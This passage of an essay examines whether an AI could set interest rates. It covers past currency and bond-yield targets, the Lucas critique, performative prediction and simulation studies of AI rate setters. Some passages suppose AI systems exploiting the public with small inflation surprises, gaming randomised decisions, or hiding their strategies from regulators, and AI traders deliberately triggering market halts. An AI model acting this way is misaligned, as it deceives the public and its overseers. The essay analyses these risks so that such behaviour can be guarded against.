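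The bank's chairman, Thomas Jordan, gave shareholders a similar explanation in *The Swiss National Bank's monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum* (2015). Without the exit, he said, the bank's holdings might have grown to several times the country's yearly output, which would have hampered monetary policy for years. He also argued that the exit had to be quick because any delay would have encouraged more speculation. He was defending his own decision, but the logic is hard to fault. If a central bank announces that it will stop buying euros at 1.20 next month, everyone will sell it euros this month. The surprise still did some harm, and the bank cut its forecast for Swiss growth that year from about 2% to just under 1%.

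### Bond yields in Australia and Japan

In March 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its policy rate to 0.25%. It had little room to cut further, so it also set a target of around 0.25% for the yield on three-year government bonds, to convince borrowers that rates would stay low. It lowered the target to 0.10% that November. The target had no stated width and worked in practice as a cap, since the bank didn't object when the yield fell below it.

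According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the Yield Target*, the bank met the target for almost the whole period, often without needing to buy any bonds. When yields rose around the world in early 2021, it bought A$7 billion of bonds. It also raised the fee for lending out the target bond from 0.25% to as much as 1%. Traders who bet against a bond borrow it, sell it and hope to buy it back more cheaply, so the higher fee made the bet more expensive. The yield returned to about 0.10%, but other three-year rates, which banks use to price their loans, moved away from it.

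Figures published on Wednesday, October 27, 2021, showed higher inflation than expected. On Thursday and Friday, traders waited for the bank to announce bond purchases at the usual time of 11:15. The bank announced none, and the yield rose from 0.24% to 0.77%. The governor had decided not to buy before the board met the next Tuesday, when it ended the target. The board later agreed that it should have discussed in advance what to do if the target was quickly losing credibility.

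The bank could have kept defending the target. By its own estimate, A$1 billion of purchases lowered the yield by 0.01 percentage points, so lowering it from 0.24% to 0.10% might have taken around A$14 billion. But the bank already owned about 60% of the target bond, and holding down the yield on the rest would have done little for borrowers. Between the inflation figures and the end of the target, the bond's yield rose by about 0.4 percentage points, while a market rate of the same maturity hardly moved.

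The Reserve Bank of Australia's purchases to support its yield target will cost an estimated A$1–2 billion. The bank reported "some reputational damage" from the exit. MNI's *RBA Took 'Considerable' Hit to Reputation* reports that a later review by the bank called the damage "considerable", because many people saw the exit as a broken promise. The first review concluded that the bank should probably have ended the target earlier in 2021. For most of September the yield was around 0.01%, well below the cap, and removing the cap then would have cost traders and the bank very little.

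The Bank of Japan kept a similar promise for much longer by repeatedly changing it. It began targeting a ten-year yield of about 0% in September 2016.

| Date | Limit on the ten-year yield |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | Around 0%, in practice within about 0.1 points either way |
| July 2018 | About 0.2 points either way |
| March 2021 | 0.25 points either way |
| December 2022 | 0.5 points either way |
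| July 2023 | 0.5 points as a guide, with a firm cap at 1% |
| October 2023 | 1% as a guide |
| March 2024 | None |

Traders had lost so much money betting against Japanese bonds that they called the trade the widow-maker. It became attractive in 2022, when other central banks raised their rates sharply. A trader who sold a ten-year bond at a yield of 0.25%, the top of the Bank of Japan's band, could lose money if yields fell, but they were unlikely to fall far. On December 20 the bank unexpectedly doubled the width of the band. The yield rose to about 0.4% that day, which lowered the price of a ten-year bond by about 1.5%. Traders had just learned that pressure could move the limit, and within weeks they had pushed the yield to 0.5%. In January 2023 the bank bought more than ¥20 trillion of bonds, a record for one month.

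The cap had other costs. The yen fell from about 115 to the dollar in March 2022 to 150 in October, partly because Japanese interest rates stayed low while American rates rose, and the government spent about ¥9 trillion to support it. By the end of March 2024, the bank had paper losses of about ¥9.4 trillion on its government bonds. But the final exit that month was quiet because the yield was about 0.75%, well below the 1% guide, so few people were betting on a break.

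### China's circuit breaker

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, to give people time to think. China introduced one on January 4, 2016. If an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved by 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day. On the first day the index fell 5% soon after lunch. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in about six minutes. On January 7 the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and the market closed for the day a minute or two after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that night.

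Many people blamed the *magnet effect*, in which trading speeds up as prices near a limit. Suppose a shareholder needs cash today and the market has already fallen by 5%. If it falls another two points, selling will be impossible until tomorrow, so the shareholder sells immediately, which pushes the market closer to the limit. People rushed because reaching the limit would take away their ability to sell. They weren't making a one-way bet against public money, since no central bank had promised to buy anything.

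The circuit breaker was not the only cause of the falls. Investors were also worried about bad manufacturing news and a weakening currency, and Chinese shares fell by roughly another 15% in the three weeks after regulators suspended the breaker. But the speed of the last two points is hard to explain without the breaker.

Evidence from other markets is mixed. A 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which capped daily share price moves at 7%, found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit but showed only weak signs of doing so towards the lower one. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where a share that hit its limit went into a five-minute auction, so nobody had to fear being locked in for long. In the United States, trading first halts after a 7% fall and halts again if the fall reaches 13%. The market hit the first limit four times in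 March 2020 and never reached the second. China's two limits were probably too close together, and its second halt was too long.

Brunnermeier thinks circuit breakers have helped contain sudden crashes, but warns that AI traders could strengthen the magnet effect or deliberately trigger a halt to shut out rivals.

### What could traders attack under an AI's mandate?

In the hypothetical mandate, the legislature publishes the 2% floor and 5% ceiling, so the limits would be as visible as sterling's floor. But traders could not force the AI's interest rate through them. A central bank offers to trade at its policy rate for only one night at a time, so if the rate is a whole percentage point too low, someone who borrows overnight gains about 0.003%. By comparison, the jump in the Australian yield lowered the bond's price by about 1.3% in two days. The Reserve Bank of Australia similarly concluded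 that any future yield target should cover a short enough period for the bank to be very confident of keeping it.

Traders could still bet that the legislature will change the band. Suppose inflation is 6% and the AI has raised the interest rate to its 5% ceiling. The AI is unlikely to cut the rate soon, so someone who sells long-term bonds risks little and will profit if the legislature raises the ceiling. The central bank has no obligation to buy those bonds, so its reserves are safe, but the selling would raise borrowing costs and put pressure on the legislature. If the legislature raised the ceiling in response, traders would expect it to do so again, as they did in Japan. A legislature that wants to change the band should therefore try to do it while the rate is near the middle, though it won't always be able to.

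The floor creates a different risk. An AI that reached its 2% floor in a recession might promise low bond yields, as the Reserve Bank of Australia did, and traders could then attack that promise.

An AI might defend such a promise better than the British government did in some respects. It wouldn't hesitate for 75 minutes over a rate rise, and it doesn't answer to voters with mortgages. But legislators do, so traders would ask how long they would let the AI continue. An AI that never gave up could also do more damage than one that did. An AI ordered only to hold the euro at 1.20 francs would have kept buying euros long after the Swiss board stopped.

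The legislature could cap the amount the AI may spend defending a band, say at $50 billion. But if the cap were public, traders would know how much they had to sell to win, and if it were secret, the public couldn't check that the AI was obeying it. A simpler rule would forbid the AI to promise any market price other than the overnight rate unless the legislature has voted for the promise, including its size and the conditions for ending it.

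## What happens when the public learns how the policymaker behaves?

Traders attack a band because they can see its edges. The public also watches what the policymaker does inside the band and changes its behaviour as it learns. A forecast based on the old behaviour can then fail.

This is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976. QuantEcon's online lecture *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation* describes the method he criticised. Government economists estimated equations for how households and firms behave, then searched for the policy with the best results, assuming the equations would stay the same. But if people plan ahead, they behave differently when the policy changes, so the equations change too. One of Lucas's targets was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow had presented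 it as a menu from which a government could choose, though they warned that the trade-off might change. Governments chose more inflation, but unemployment did not fall on average.

An AI could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose that output really follows y = π − πᵉ, as in the earlier model, so only surprise inflation moves it. In the AI's training data, inflation averaged 2% and the public expected 2% every year. When chance pushed inflation up to 3%, output rose 1% above normal. The AI fits y = π − 2, which matches the data perfectly, and predicts that 4% inflation will hold output 2% above normal. That may work for a year, but then the public comes to expect 4%, and output returns to normal while inflation stays at 4%.

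Testing the AI on other years from the same period would not reveal the error, because expectations never changed in those years either. A 3% cap on inflation would reduce the useless inflation from two percentage points to one. But the AI would still predict that higher inflation raises output, so it would set inflation at the cap every year.

### Does retraining correct the error?

Retraining the AI on fresh data may not solve the problem. Suppose that the public learns to expect each new inflation rate, and that the AI then refits its equation to the latest years only. If its sole objective is to hold output 2% above normal, the first refit gives y = π − 4, so it raises inflation to 6%. Later refits lead it to raise inflation to 8% and then 10%. Each refitted equation accurately describes the years it was fitted to, but its predictions fail once the public expects the new inflation rate.

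An AI that also dislikes inflation does better. If its loss function is (π − 2)² + 0.5(y − 2)², as in the earlier example, the ideal inflation rate is 2%. Inflation then climbs in the same shrinking steps as it did under discretion in that example and settles at 3%, one point too high. At 3%, the AI's forecasts come true, so further retraining changes nothing, and society is no better off than it was under discretion.

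*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of this process. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Let θ be a model and D(θ) the data people generate once that model is in use. The model θ is performatively stable if no other model would do better on D(θ). It is performatively optimal if no other model θ′ would do better on D(θ′) than θ does on D(θ). In the inflation example, 3% is stable and 2% is optimal.

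Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can move when the model moves by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how strongly a change in the data can change the slope of the loss. The paper's β also limits the effect of changing the model, but this step of the proof needs only the effect of the data. Each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value.

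In the example, expected inflation moves one for one with policy, so ε is 1, and β is also 1. For the AI that cares only about output, γ is 1 too, so the condition fails and inflation climbs forever. If the AI also dislikes inflation, γ rises to 3, and each round closes two thirds of the remaining distance.

Retraining can also make an AI's forecasts alternate without ever settling. Suppose an AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and the central bank steps in to prevent it whenever the forecast is 50% or more. After a forecast of zero, the run happens, so the AI learns to forecast 100%. The central bank then prevents the next run, and the AI learns to forecast zero again. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which no stable model exists.

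They also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the public reacts weakly enough. The gap is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when the data move by one unit. In the example, L is 3 when inflation is between 2% and 3%, so the theorem allows a gap of up to 2 percentage points. The actual gap is 1 point, which is the whole inflation bias, so the guarantee is of little use to a central bank.

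Using the theory doesn't require knowing why people react, which is an advantage. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that the theory assumes a smooth reaction instead of modelling people's goals. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts it to neural networks, which an AI policymaker would probably use. But the theory also assumes that the same model produces the same reaction, whatever happened before. A public that has lived through 10% inflation may respond to a promise of 2% differently from one that hasn't.

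To find the optimal policy, the AI has to compare how policies perform once the public has adapted to each of them. It then has to stick to the best one. Correcting the error that Lucas identified doesn't remove time inconsistency, so an AI that knows the true equation but chooses its policy again each year also ends up at 3%.

### A government that keeps re-estimating

Thomas Sargent's book *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999) examines whether something like this happened in the United States. On one account, inflation fell in the 1980s because economists persuaded officials that the trade-off with unemployment was temporary. On the other, officials never gave up the method that Lucas had criticised. They kept re-estimating the Phillips curve and chose lower inflation as the estimated trade-off worsened.

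In Sargent's model of the second account, the government re-estimates the curve and then picks the inflation rate that is best according to its latest estimate. As data accumulate, the government can settle into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its model is wrong but fits everything it observes. According to QuantEcon, these equilibria produce the same high inflation as discretion, or something worse, except in a case where the public's own forecasts are subtly wrong.

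The government sometimes escapes high inflation if it gives recent data extra weight, as a forecaster who suspects that the economy is changing would. The earlier example helps show why. Suppose half the AI's data come from years when inflation averaged 4% and half from years when it averaged 2%, with a standard deviation of one point around each average. The public expected the average each time, so output was normal on average in both periods. Fitting the equation to all the data gives y = 0.5(π − 3). Each point of inflation now seems to raise output by only half as much, so the AI chooses about 2.6% inflation, compared with 3.3% if it had trained on the 4% years alone. The more average inflation has varied, the weaker the trade-off looks and the closer the AI moves to 2%.

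*Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) shows that such escapes recur and bring inflation close to the rate a government would choose if it could commit to a policy. The government lowers inflation this far because it becomes too sure that inflation cannot affect unemployment. Low inflation doesn't last, because a long calm period removes the evidence that led the government to lower it. If the AI in the example discarded its 4% years, the fitted trade-off would return to full strength and inflation would start rising slowly.

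A delegator could therefore mistake a temporary escape for a permanent improvement. Keeping old data helps. So does giving the AI a measure of expected inflation, such as a survey, so that it can separate surprise inflation from expected inflation. The learning method also matters. In *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation*, Sargent and Williams find that a government's assumptions about how its estimates drift affect both whether it settles down and how long low inflation lasts.

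The historical evidence does not show that American policymakers followed this path. *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* fits American data with a model in which the self-confirming outcome is low inflation. In that model, inflation rises sharply when policymakers underestimate both the unemployment rate the economy can sustain and how long inflation lasts. This is closer to Orphanides's account of the 1970s, in which officials misjudged how much room the economy had to grow.

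### Learning the wrong lesson from success

Re-estimation may also have slowed the Fed's response to inflation in 2021. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* reproduces parts of a 2025 study by Sargent and Noah Williams, who built an artificial Fed that re-estimates its model of the economy every quarter and then computes its best interest rate. By 2019, its estimates implied that inflation fades quickly and responds only weakly to output. When inflation surged in 2021, its recommended rate barely moved. With its estimates from January 2000, the recommended rate would have been well above 4% before the real Fed acted.

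Sargent and Williams suggest that the Fed's earlier success produced those beliefs. If a central bank always responds firmly to inflation, inflation fades quickly. A bank whose statistical model ignores this response will conclude that inflation fades on its own. In QuantEcon's version of their model, the share of this quarter's inflation that carries over to the next falls from nearly all to about half as policy becomes more aggressive. The central bank could discover its mistake by responding less firmly for a while, but it has no reason to try while its policy is succeeding.

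The artificial Fed's recommendations have a correlation of 0.95 with actual interest rates since 1991. The correlation is high partly because each quarter's calculation starts from the rate the real Fed had set and penalises large changes. The comparison with the beliefs of 2000 is more informative, since only the beliefs differ. Sargent and Williams also acknowledge that government finances may instead have caused the Fed's slow response.

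An AI policymaker retrained on twenty years of its own good results would face the same danger. Its delegator could require it to keep training on data from before it took office, and to test each new version on episodes like the 1970s. If a new version reacts much less than its predecessor to the same inflation, the delegator should find out why before the new version takes over.

### Training on simulated people who adapt

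Experiments on a real economy are expensive, so some researchers have built simulations in which the people learn too. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) was an early and influential attempt. Its simulated workers gather materials, trade, build houses and pay income tax. The tax planner and the workers all learn by trial and error. The planner tries to improve social welfare, while each worker tries to get the most from post-tax income and leisure. Each run covers ten tax years, and the planner can change the tax rates at the start of each year.

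Training easily becomes unstable when the workers and the planner learn at the same time. Zheng and colleagues gradually introduced first the disutility of work and then taxes. They initially made tax rates highly random, so the workers knew how to respond to many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise seriously.

The workers learned to lower their taxes by timing their income. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first $50,000 of yearly income and 20% on anything above that. Someone who earns $100,000 in each of two years pays $60,000 in total, while someone who earns nothing in the first year and $200,000 in the second pays $50,000. No equation estimated from people with steady incomes would predict this behavior. The planner's taxes still performed better than a standard formula from tax theory, because the planner had learned its rates from workers who were already timing their income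 this way.

Zheng and colleagues write that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". The claim is reasonable within the simulation, where behaviour changes whenever policy does. But the researchers chose what the simulated workers want and what they can do. A real taxpayer can also set up a company, move abroad or campaign against the tax, and a planner trained without those options has not learned how to respond to them. Zheng and colleagues also warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy.

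*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trial-and-error workers with language models. Up to 100 simulated workers, each with a short biography and an income drawn from US census data, decide how many hours to work. Another language model sets the tax rates for seven income brackets. It may move each rate by at most 20 percentage points at a time, which is a generous step limit.

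The most useful result for a bounded mandate is that the planner did better when it could act less often, up to a point. Workers needed about 120 simulation steps to finish adjusting to a tax change, so a planner that acts too soon judges its policy by their first reactions. With tax years of 8 and 16 steps, the planner reached 62% and 65% of the best achievable welfare. It reached 85% with 64 steps and 90% with 128, and doubling the tax year again brought no further gain.

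Changes in interest rates can take more than a year to have their full effect, and the imaginary mandate allows eight decisions a year. In the simulation, that resembles a tax year of 15 steps or fewer. The AI can't wait a year between decisions when a recession is starting, but it can delay drawing conclusions from them. The delegator could let it change the rate at every meeting but retrain only every few years.

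Karten and colleagues also had workers vote each year on whether to keep the planner, and they argue that this mitigates the Lucas critique by letting the rules evolve. That seems unlikely, because frequent changes of planner give people more policies to learn about and less time to learn each one. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or drifted depending on who won. With three workers, two kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off.

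These workers are also a fairly compliant public. All of them run on the same small language model, and some of their prompts include an explicit statement that they should work more because working less had reduced their wellbeing, a conclusion real taxpayers have to reach on their own.

People may adapt far more slowly than economic theory assumes. Shi (2025), in *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?*, simulated a household that learns by trial and error how much to save and how much cash to hold. The money supply was constant for about 27 years, then began without warning to grow by 1% a day, which would multiply prices about 38-fold in a year. A household with perfect understanding would cut its cash holdings by around 90%. After about 60 years of the new policy, the learning household had cut them by only 22% to 25%, and the version that experimented more made the larger cut.

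If people learned this slowly, a policymaker could fool them for a long time. Suppose expected inflation moves only a quarter of the way from 2% to 4%. Inflation of 4% would then still raise output by 1.5%, and an AI that had forecast a 2% rise in output would think it had been nearly right. But Shi did not match the household's learning to data on real people, and attributes some of the slowness to the learning method. Shi chose such an extreme change because the household struggled to notice small ones. That difficulty may be realistic, since people who barely notice a rise in inflation from 2% to 2.5% have little reason to respond to it. An AI could learn that small surprises are safe and keep adding to them until people noticed.

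### Traders who read the central bank better than it reads them

Trading AIs might adapt much faster than Shi's household. In the paper he presented at Jackson Hole in August 2026, Brunnermeier describes a scenario he calls asymmetric understanding, in which one side can predict the other's responses but not vice versa. A trading AI can train on a central bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions. The central bank can't study the AI in the same way, because nobody can fully translate the AI's learned decision rule into human concepts.

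Brunnermeier warns that traders could manoeuvre a central bank into a position that it recognises too late. He compares this to a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which professional commentators took for a mistake and understood only later. For example, traders might borrow so heavily that a necessary rise in interest rates would set off a financial crisis. The central bank would then have to give up the rise or rescue the traders. This borrowing looks safer when the central bank is more predictable.

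In this scenario, he writes, the Lucas critique "bites twice". AI traders adjust to an announced policy faster and more thoroughly than people do, so relationships estimated from past data break down sooner. Economists' usual remedy, looking beneath behaviour for things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, also stops working. An AI trader's equivalent is hard to find in its weights, and its behaviour can change with a new prompt or more training. Economists can still test how trading systems respond to different inputs, but the results may not hold for the next version.

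Brunnermeier proposes strict, blunt rules. A finely tuned rule depends on knowing how traders will respond, which the central bank doesn't know, and its complexity gives them more to exploit. He admits that blunt rules are a step backwards, since they penalise good and bad risks alike. Keeping the rules secret wouldn't help for long, because AI traders would infer them from the central bank's behaviour. He concludes that the only ambiguity that would last is genuine randomisation within announced bounds.

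Suppose an AI's formula gives an interest rate of 4%, and the law tells it to choose 3.75%, 4% or 4.25% with equal probability. Traders who know the formula still can't be sure of the next decision. The randomness does little harm, since the typical deviation from the formula is only 0.2 percentage points. But its benefit is also limited, because over eight independent decisions the average deviation is typically about 0.07 points, which anyone trading longer-term bonds can almost ignore.

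Randomisation seems better suited to rescues than to ordinary interest-rate decisions, where predictability mostly helps because banks and firms can plan ahead. If traders know that the central bank will buy bonds whenever prices fall by 10%, they can borrow more and keep only enough capital to absorb a 10% fall. If the trigger could be anywhere between 10% and 20%, they need more capital. Someone other than the AI should draw the random numbers, because otherwise an AI biased towards higher rates could keep choosing 4.25% and present the choice as random.

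*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) gives the opposite advice on rescues. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, too fast for a committee to respond. A private AI deciding whether to sell will consider what the central bank is likely to do, and if the bank looks unprepared, selling first may be the best choice. They therefore favour emergency lending that starts automatically at preset triggers, with safeguards such as collateral agreed in advance. Which advice is better depends on whether panic among traders who doubt that help will come is a greater danger than excessive risk-taking by traders who know it will. A random trigger within a published range would be a compromise, though it would reassure traders less.

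If the delegator published an AI policymaker's weights so that everyone could inspect them, traders could run their own copy on thousands of hypothetical economic reports and learn which ones would make it cut rates. Publishing only a fingerprint of the weights, as suggested earlier, would avoid giving traders a copy. They could still train a model to imitate its past decisions, and a machine that responds consistently is probably easier to imitate than a committee whose members change.

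### Rajan's replies

Raghuram Rajan, the former governor of India's central bank, replied to Brunnermeier at the symposium. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he asks whether the contest is really between humans and AI, since both central banks and traders will have people and AI working together. He also doubts that humans are much easier to understand or better aligned than AI. Some existing protections don't require anyone to understand a trader's reasoning. Banks already demand collateral from borrowers they can't understand, and regulators limit how much traders may borrow and require owners to risk their own money.

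These are strong points against the idea that AI makes financial regulation hopeless, but weaker ones against the second half of Brunnermeier's claim about the Lucas critique. Collateral protects a lender from a trader it doesn't understand, but it doesn't help a central bank predict how thousands of such traders will respond to a change in interest rates. A central bank's own AI might help with that prediction, provided it is about as capable as the traders' systems.

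Rajan thinks the greatest danger may be that many AIs act alike, as investors did in 1987 when they used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fell. To test how likely this is, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three different poems. This shows little about trading, since systems that write different poems can still all sell when prices fall. Danielsson and Uthemann expect more uniformity, because most firms will get their AI from a handful of suppliers and train it on similar data to maximise profit. Research that both Brunnermeier and Rajan cite suggests that the type of AI matters. In it, simple trial-and-error traders coordinated more than language models, which behaved less predictably.

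Brunnermeier presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and he thinks AI's benefits to finance will probably outweigh its dangers. Rajan concludes that the proposed policy changes need "more experience and debate". Saphir reported for Reuters that Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, and other central bankers at the symposium were more concerned with AI's near-term effects, though Collins thought such papers useful for discussion.

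Supervisors could start gathering evidence now. Danielsson and Uthemann propose direct links through which a regulator's AI could query private AIs about how they would respond to a market shock or policy change. Under a bounded mandate, the delegator could use these links to test a proposed band before adopting it, which would reveal reactions that no historical data contain. The responses would be less useful if the private AIs could detect that a query came from a regulator, since their owners profit from keeping their real strategies hidden.

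## How well do AI policymakers perform in simulated economies?

The evidence on how well an AI would set interest rates comes from model economies, where trained AIs have usually done better than Taylor's formula. Their advantage ranges from nothing to more than 80%, depending mostly on which economy the researchers built. No study has reported results for an AI under a full set of limits like those in the legislature's imaginary mandate.

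### Learning by trial and error

Most of these studies use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores instead of from examples of correct answers. The *state* is what the program observes, such as inflation and unemployment. The *action* is the interest rate it sets. The *reward* is a score for the result, usually the negative of society's loss. The program starts with more or less arbitrary choices, runs through many simulations, called episodes, and gradually shifts towards the actions that led to better scores.

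Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, include a version simple enough to follow by hand. Their economy is a set of linear equations fitted to US data from 1955 to 2025. Each quarter the program can raise the rate by half a percentage point, cut it by half a point or leave it alone. The imaginary mandate allows the same, since it permits two quarter-point moves a quarter. An episode lasts up to 20 years, and the reward each quarter is

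r = −[(π − 2)² + 0.5(u − 4.5)² + 0.1(Δi)²]

where π is inflation, u is unemployment and Δi is the change in the interest rate. If inflation is 4%, unemployment is 4.5% and the program has just raised the rate by half a point, the reward is −4.025.

The program uses a method called Q-learning. It keeps a table with 1,512 rows, one for each combination of rough ranges of inflation, unemployment, output and the interest rate. Each row has three cells, one per action, and each cell holds an estimate of the total reward to come. Suppose the cell for "raise" holds −600. The program raises the rate, receives a reward of −4.025, and moves to a row whose best cell holds −590. Later rewards count 1% less per quarter, so this result suggests a value for raising of −4.025 + 0.99 × (−590) = −588.1. The program moves the cell a tenth of the way there, to −598.8. One time in ten it acts at random, so that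 it also learns about actions with low estimates.

Larger systems replace the table with neural networks. Often one network, the actor, picks the interest rate, and a second, the critic, estimates the long-run value of that choice. The critic is useful because a rate rise may score badly for several quarters before inflation falls.

Reinforcement learning programs learn partly through random experiments that would be unacceptable in a real country, so they train in simulations, and their performance depends heavily on the simulator. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these programs are sensitive to small design choices and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. Rawat also finds that where economists can compute the best policy exactly, that method generally matches or beats reinforcement learning.

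### A small table beats the neural networks

Wang and colleagues compared nine learning methods with two versions of Taylor's rule and with never changing the rate. The simple table method scored highest, with an average total reward of −615, compared with −681 for the best neural network and −683 for Taylor's rule. A more elaborate table method, which could move the rate by a full point and trained for longer, did worse than the simple one.

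The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Scores varied so much between episodes that, with 100 to 200 episodes per method, the table's lead over Taylor's rule is only about 1.1 to 1.6 times its standard error, so luck could explain it. Never changing the interest rate scored −715, just 5% worse than Taylor's rule. It is hard to tell a good rate-setter from a mediocre one in an economy where the interest rate seems to matter so little.

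### Did an AI beat the Fed?

In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) built two simulated economies from US data for mid-1987 to mid-2007, one using linear equations and the other using small neural networks. They trained reinforcement-learning agents to set interest rates in each, with the sole restriction that rates could not go below zero. They then reran those twenty years under different policies and scored each policy by its loss, which is the average of the squared distance of inflation from 2% and the squared output gap.

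| Policy | Loss in the linear economy | Loss in the neural-network economy |
|---|---|---|
| What the Fed actually did | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor's original formula | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Formula with double weight on the output gap | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Best learned linear policy | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Best learned nonlinear policy | not tested | 1.04 |

In the neural-network economy, the learned linear policies reduced the loss by at least 35% compared with the Fed's actual decisions, and the nonlinear ones by at least 43%. Compared with the best of the common formulas, the reductions were 9% and 19%. In the linear economy, the best learned policy improved on the Fed by only 6%. Most of the gain in the neural-network economy came from steadier output. Under the best policy, the typical output gap fell from 1.7% to 1.2%, while the typical inflation miss barely changed.

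Hinterlang and Tänzer prefer the neural-network economy because it fits the data better, but in that economy, oddly, a higher interest rate tends to *raise* inflation when output is below normal. They suggest that this pattern comes from the 1990s data, when inflation fell as the economy recovered, partly because computers were getting cheaper. A central bank in this economy can therefore cut rates in a slump and both raise output and lower inflation. Taylor's formula does so badly there because it keeps the rate too high in a slump, which pushes inflation up and output further down. An AI trained in this economy may have learned mainly to exploit the coincidence of recovery and falling inflation in the 1990s.

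The best learned linear policy is short enough to print:

i = 0.86 + 1.35π + 0.78y

With inflation at 4% and an output gap of 1%, this formula gives an interest rate of about 7.0%, compared with 7.5% from Taylor's original. A legislature that liked this policy could publish the formula and wouldn't need to give an AI any discretion.

### Where the advantage comes from

*Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* (Flak, 2025) gives the clearest account of when an AI beats a formula. Flak first checked the method in a simple economy where the best policy is known. The AI typically missed the inflation target by 2.48 points, compared with 2.47 for the best possible policy and 2.54 for a Taylor rule.

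The main economy uses US data from 1969 to 2024. When inflation is above 2%, people's forecasts give about 77% of the weight to last quarter's inflation and the rest to the 2% target. When it is below 2%, they mostly trust the target. The AI's inputs are inflation, the output gap and the last interest rate, and its score also penalises changes in the rate. Its loss was 11% lower than that of Taylor's original formula, even though the formula also used the normal real interest rate, which drifts over time and was not given to the AI. When Flak searched for better weights for the formula, the AI's advantage shrank to about 6%.

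Flak then varied how people form expectations. With linear expectations, the AI only tied with Taylor's formula, and Flak thinks a tuned formula would have won easily. With more strongly nonlinear expectations, the AI's loss was 49% lower than the formula's. It is hard to tell from the data which economy is right, because the nonlinear expectations behind the 11% result fit past surveys only about 1% better than the linear ones. The estimated gain from delegating to an AI instead of a formula therefore ranges from zero to about half, depending on a detail that economists can barely measure. In a first trial on the Fed's large model of the US economy, the AI's loss was 5% lower than that of a Taylor rule.

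Flak's AI also had no step limit, and its quarterly rate changes had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.45 for the Fed's since 1990. If the AI's changes follow a bell curve, about three quarters of them would have broken the imaginary mandate's limit of half a point a quarter. The limit would have to be in place during training, because an AI restricted to half a point has to start changing the rate early, and it would not learn to do so if it could move the rate by two points whenever it needed to.

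Some of the AI's good behaviour came from how Flak designed the simulated public. In early experiments, the AI learned to keep inflation too high to guard against deflation when the interest rate is stuck at zero. Flak considered this unrealistic and changed the public so that it would not expect deflation. Flak also noted that making people's trust in the target depend on the central bank's record should discourage the AI from systematically creating surprise inflation. These choices are sensible, but because of them the results can't show whether an AI would behave this well with a public that was easier to exploit.

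### Would the gains survive a public that reacts?

People do not respond to the policy itself in any of these training economies. The equations in Wang and colleagues and in Hinterlang and Tänzer stay fixed whatever the AI does. In Flak's model, the public observes past inflation but does not try to work out what kind of policymaker it faces. This omission could bias the results in either direction. The AI gets no benefit from being predictably tough, which would lower expected inflation in reality, and it faces no penalty for a habit that people would eventually notice.

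The historical comparison has a related weakness. To rerun 1987–2007, Hinterlang and Tänzer calculated how far inflation and output differed from their equations' predictions each quarter, treated the differences as shocks, and applied the same shocks under every policy. But some of those shocks were probably people's reactions to the Fed's actual policy. If inflation fell in 1995 because people had come to trust Fed chairman Alan Greenspan, the simulation would treat the fall as a shock and include it under the AI's policy too. Hinterlang and Tänzer reply that the effect should be small, since the Fed was informally targeting inflation throughout the period and they change only the formula. That's plausible for policies close to the Fed's own, but less so for ones that would cut the loss by almost half.

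The AI also had better information than the Fed. The replay gives it the exact output gap, based on later data, whereas the Fed had to rely on early estimates. Errors in those estimates did great damage in the 1970s. Flak found that hiding the output gap raised the AI's loss by about two thirds. When Wang and colleagues added modest random errors to a program's observations, the program made little progress in the training time they allowed.

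Hinterlang and Tänzer ran a better test by putting their linear policies into eleven other economic models. In most of these models, people understand the policy and plan ahead. They compared how much inflation and output varied under each policy with how much they varied under Taylor's original formula.

The linear policy printed above, the best from the neural-network economy, did 11% worse than Taylor's formula on average. A second learned policy, which also uses the previous quarter's inflation and output, did 19% better. But a formula that raises the rate by 2 points for each point of inflation did 15% better without machine learning. The nonlinear policies, which had produced the 43% result, were not tested because they would have required much harder calculations.

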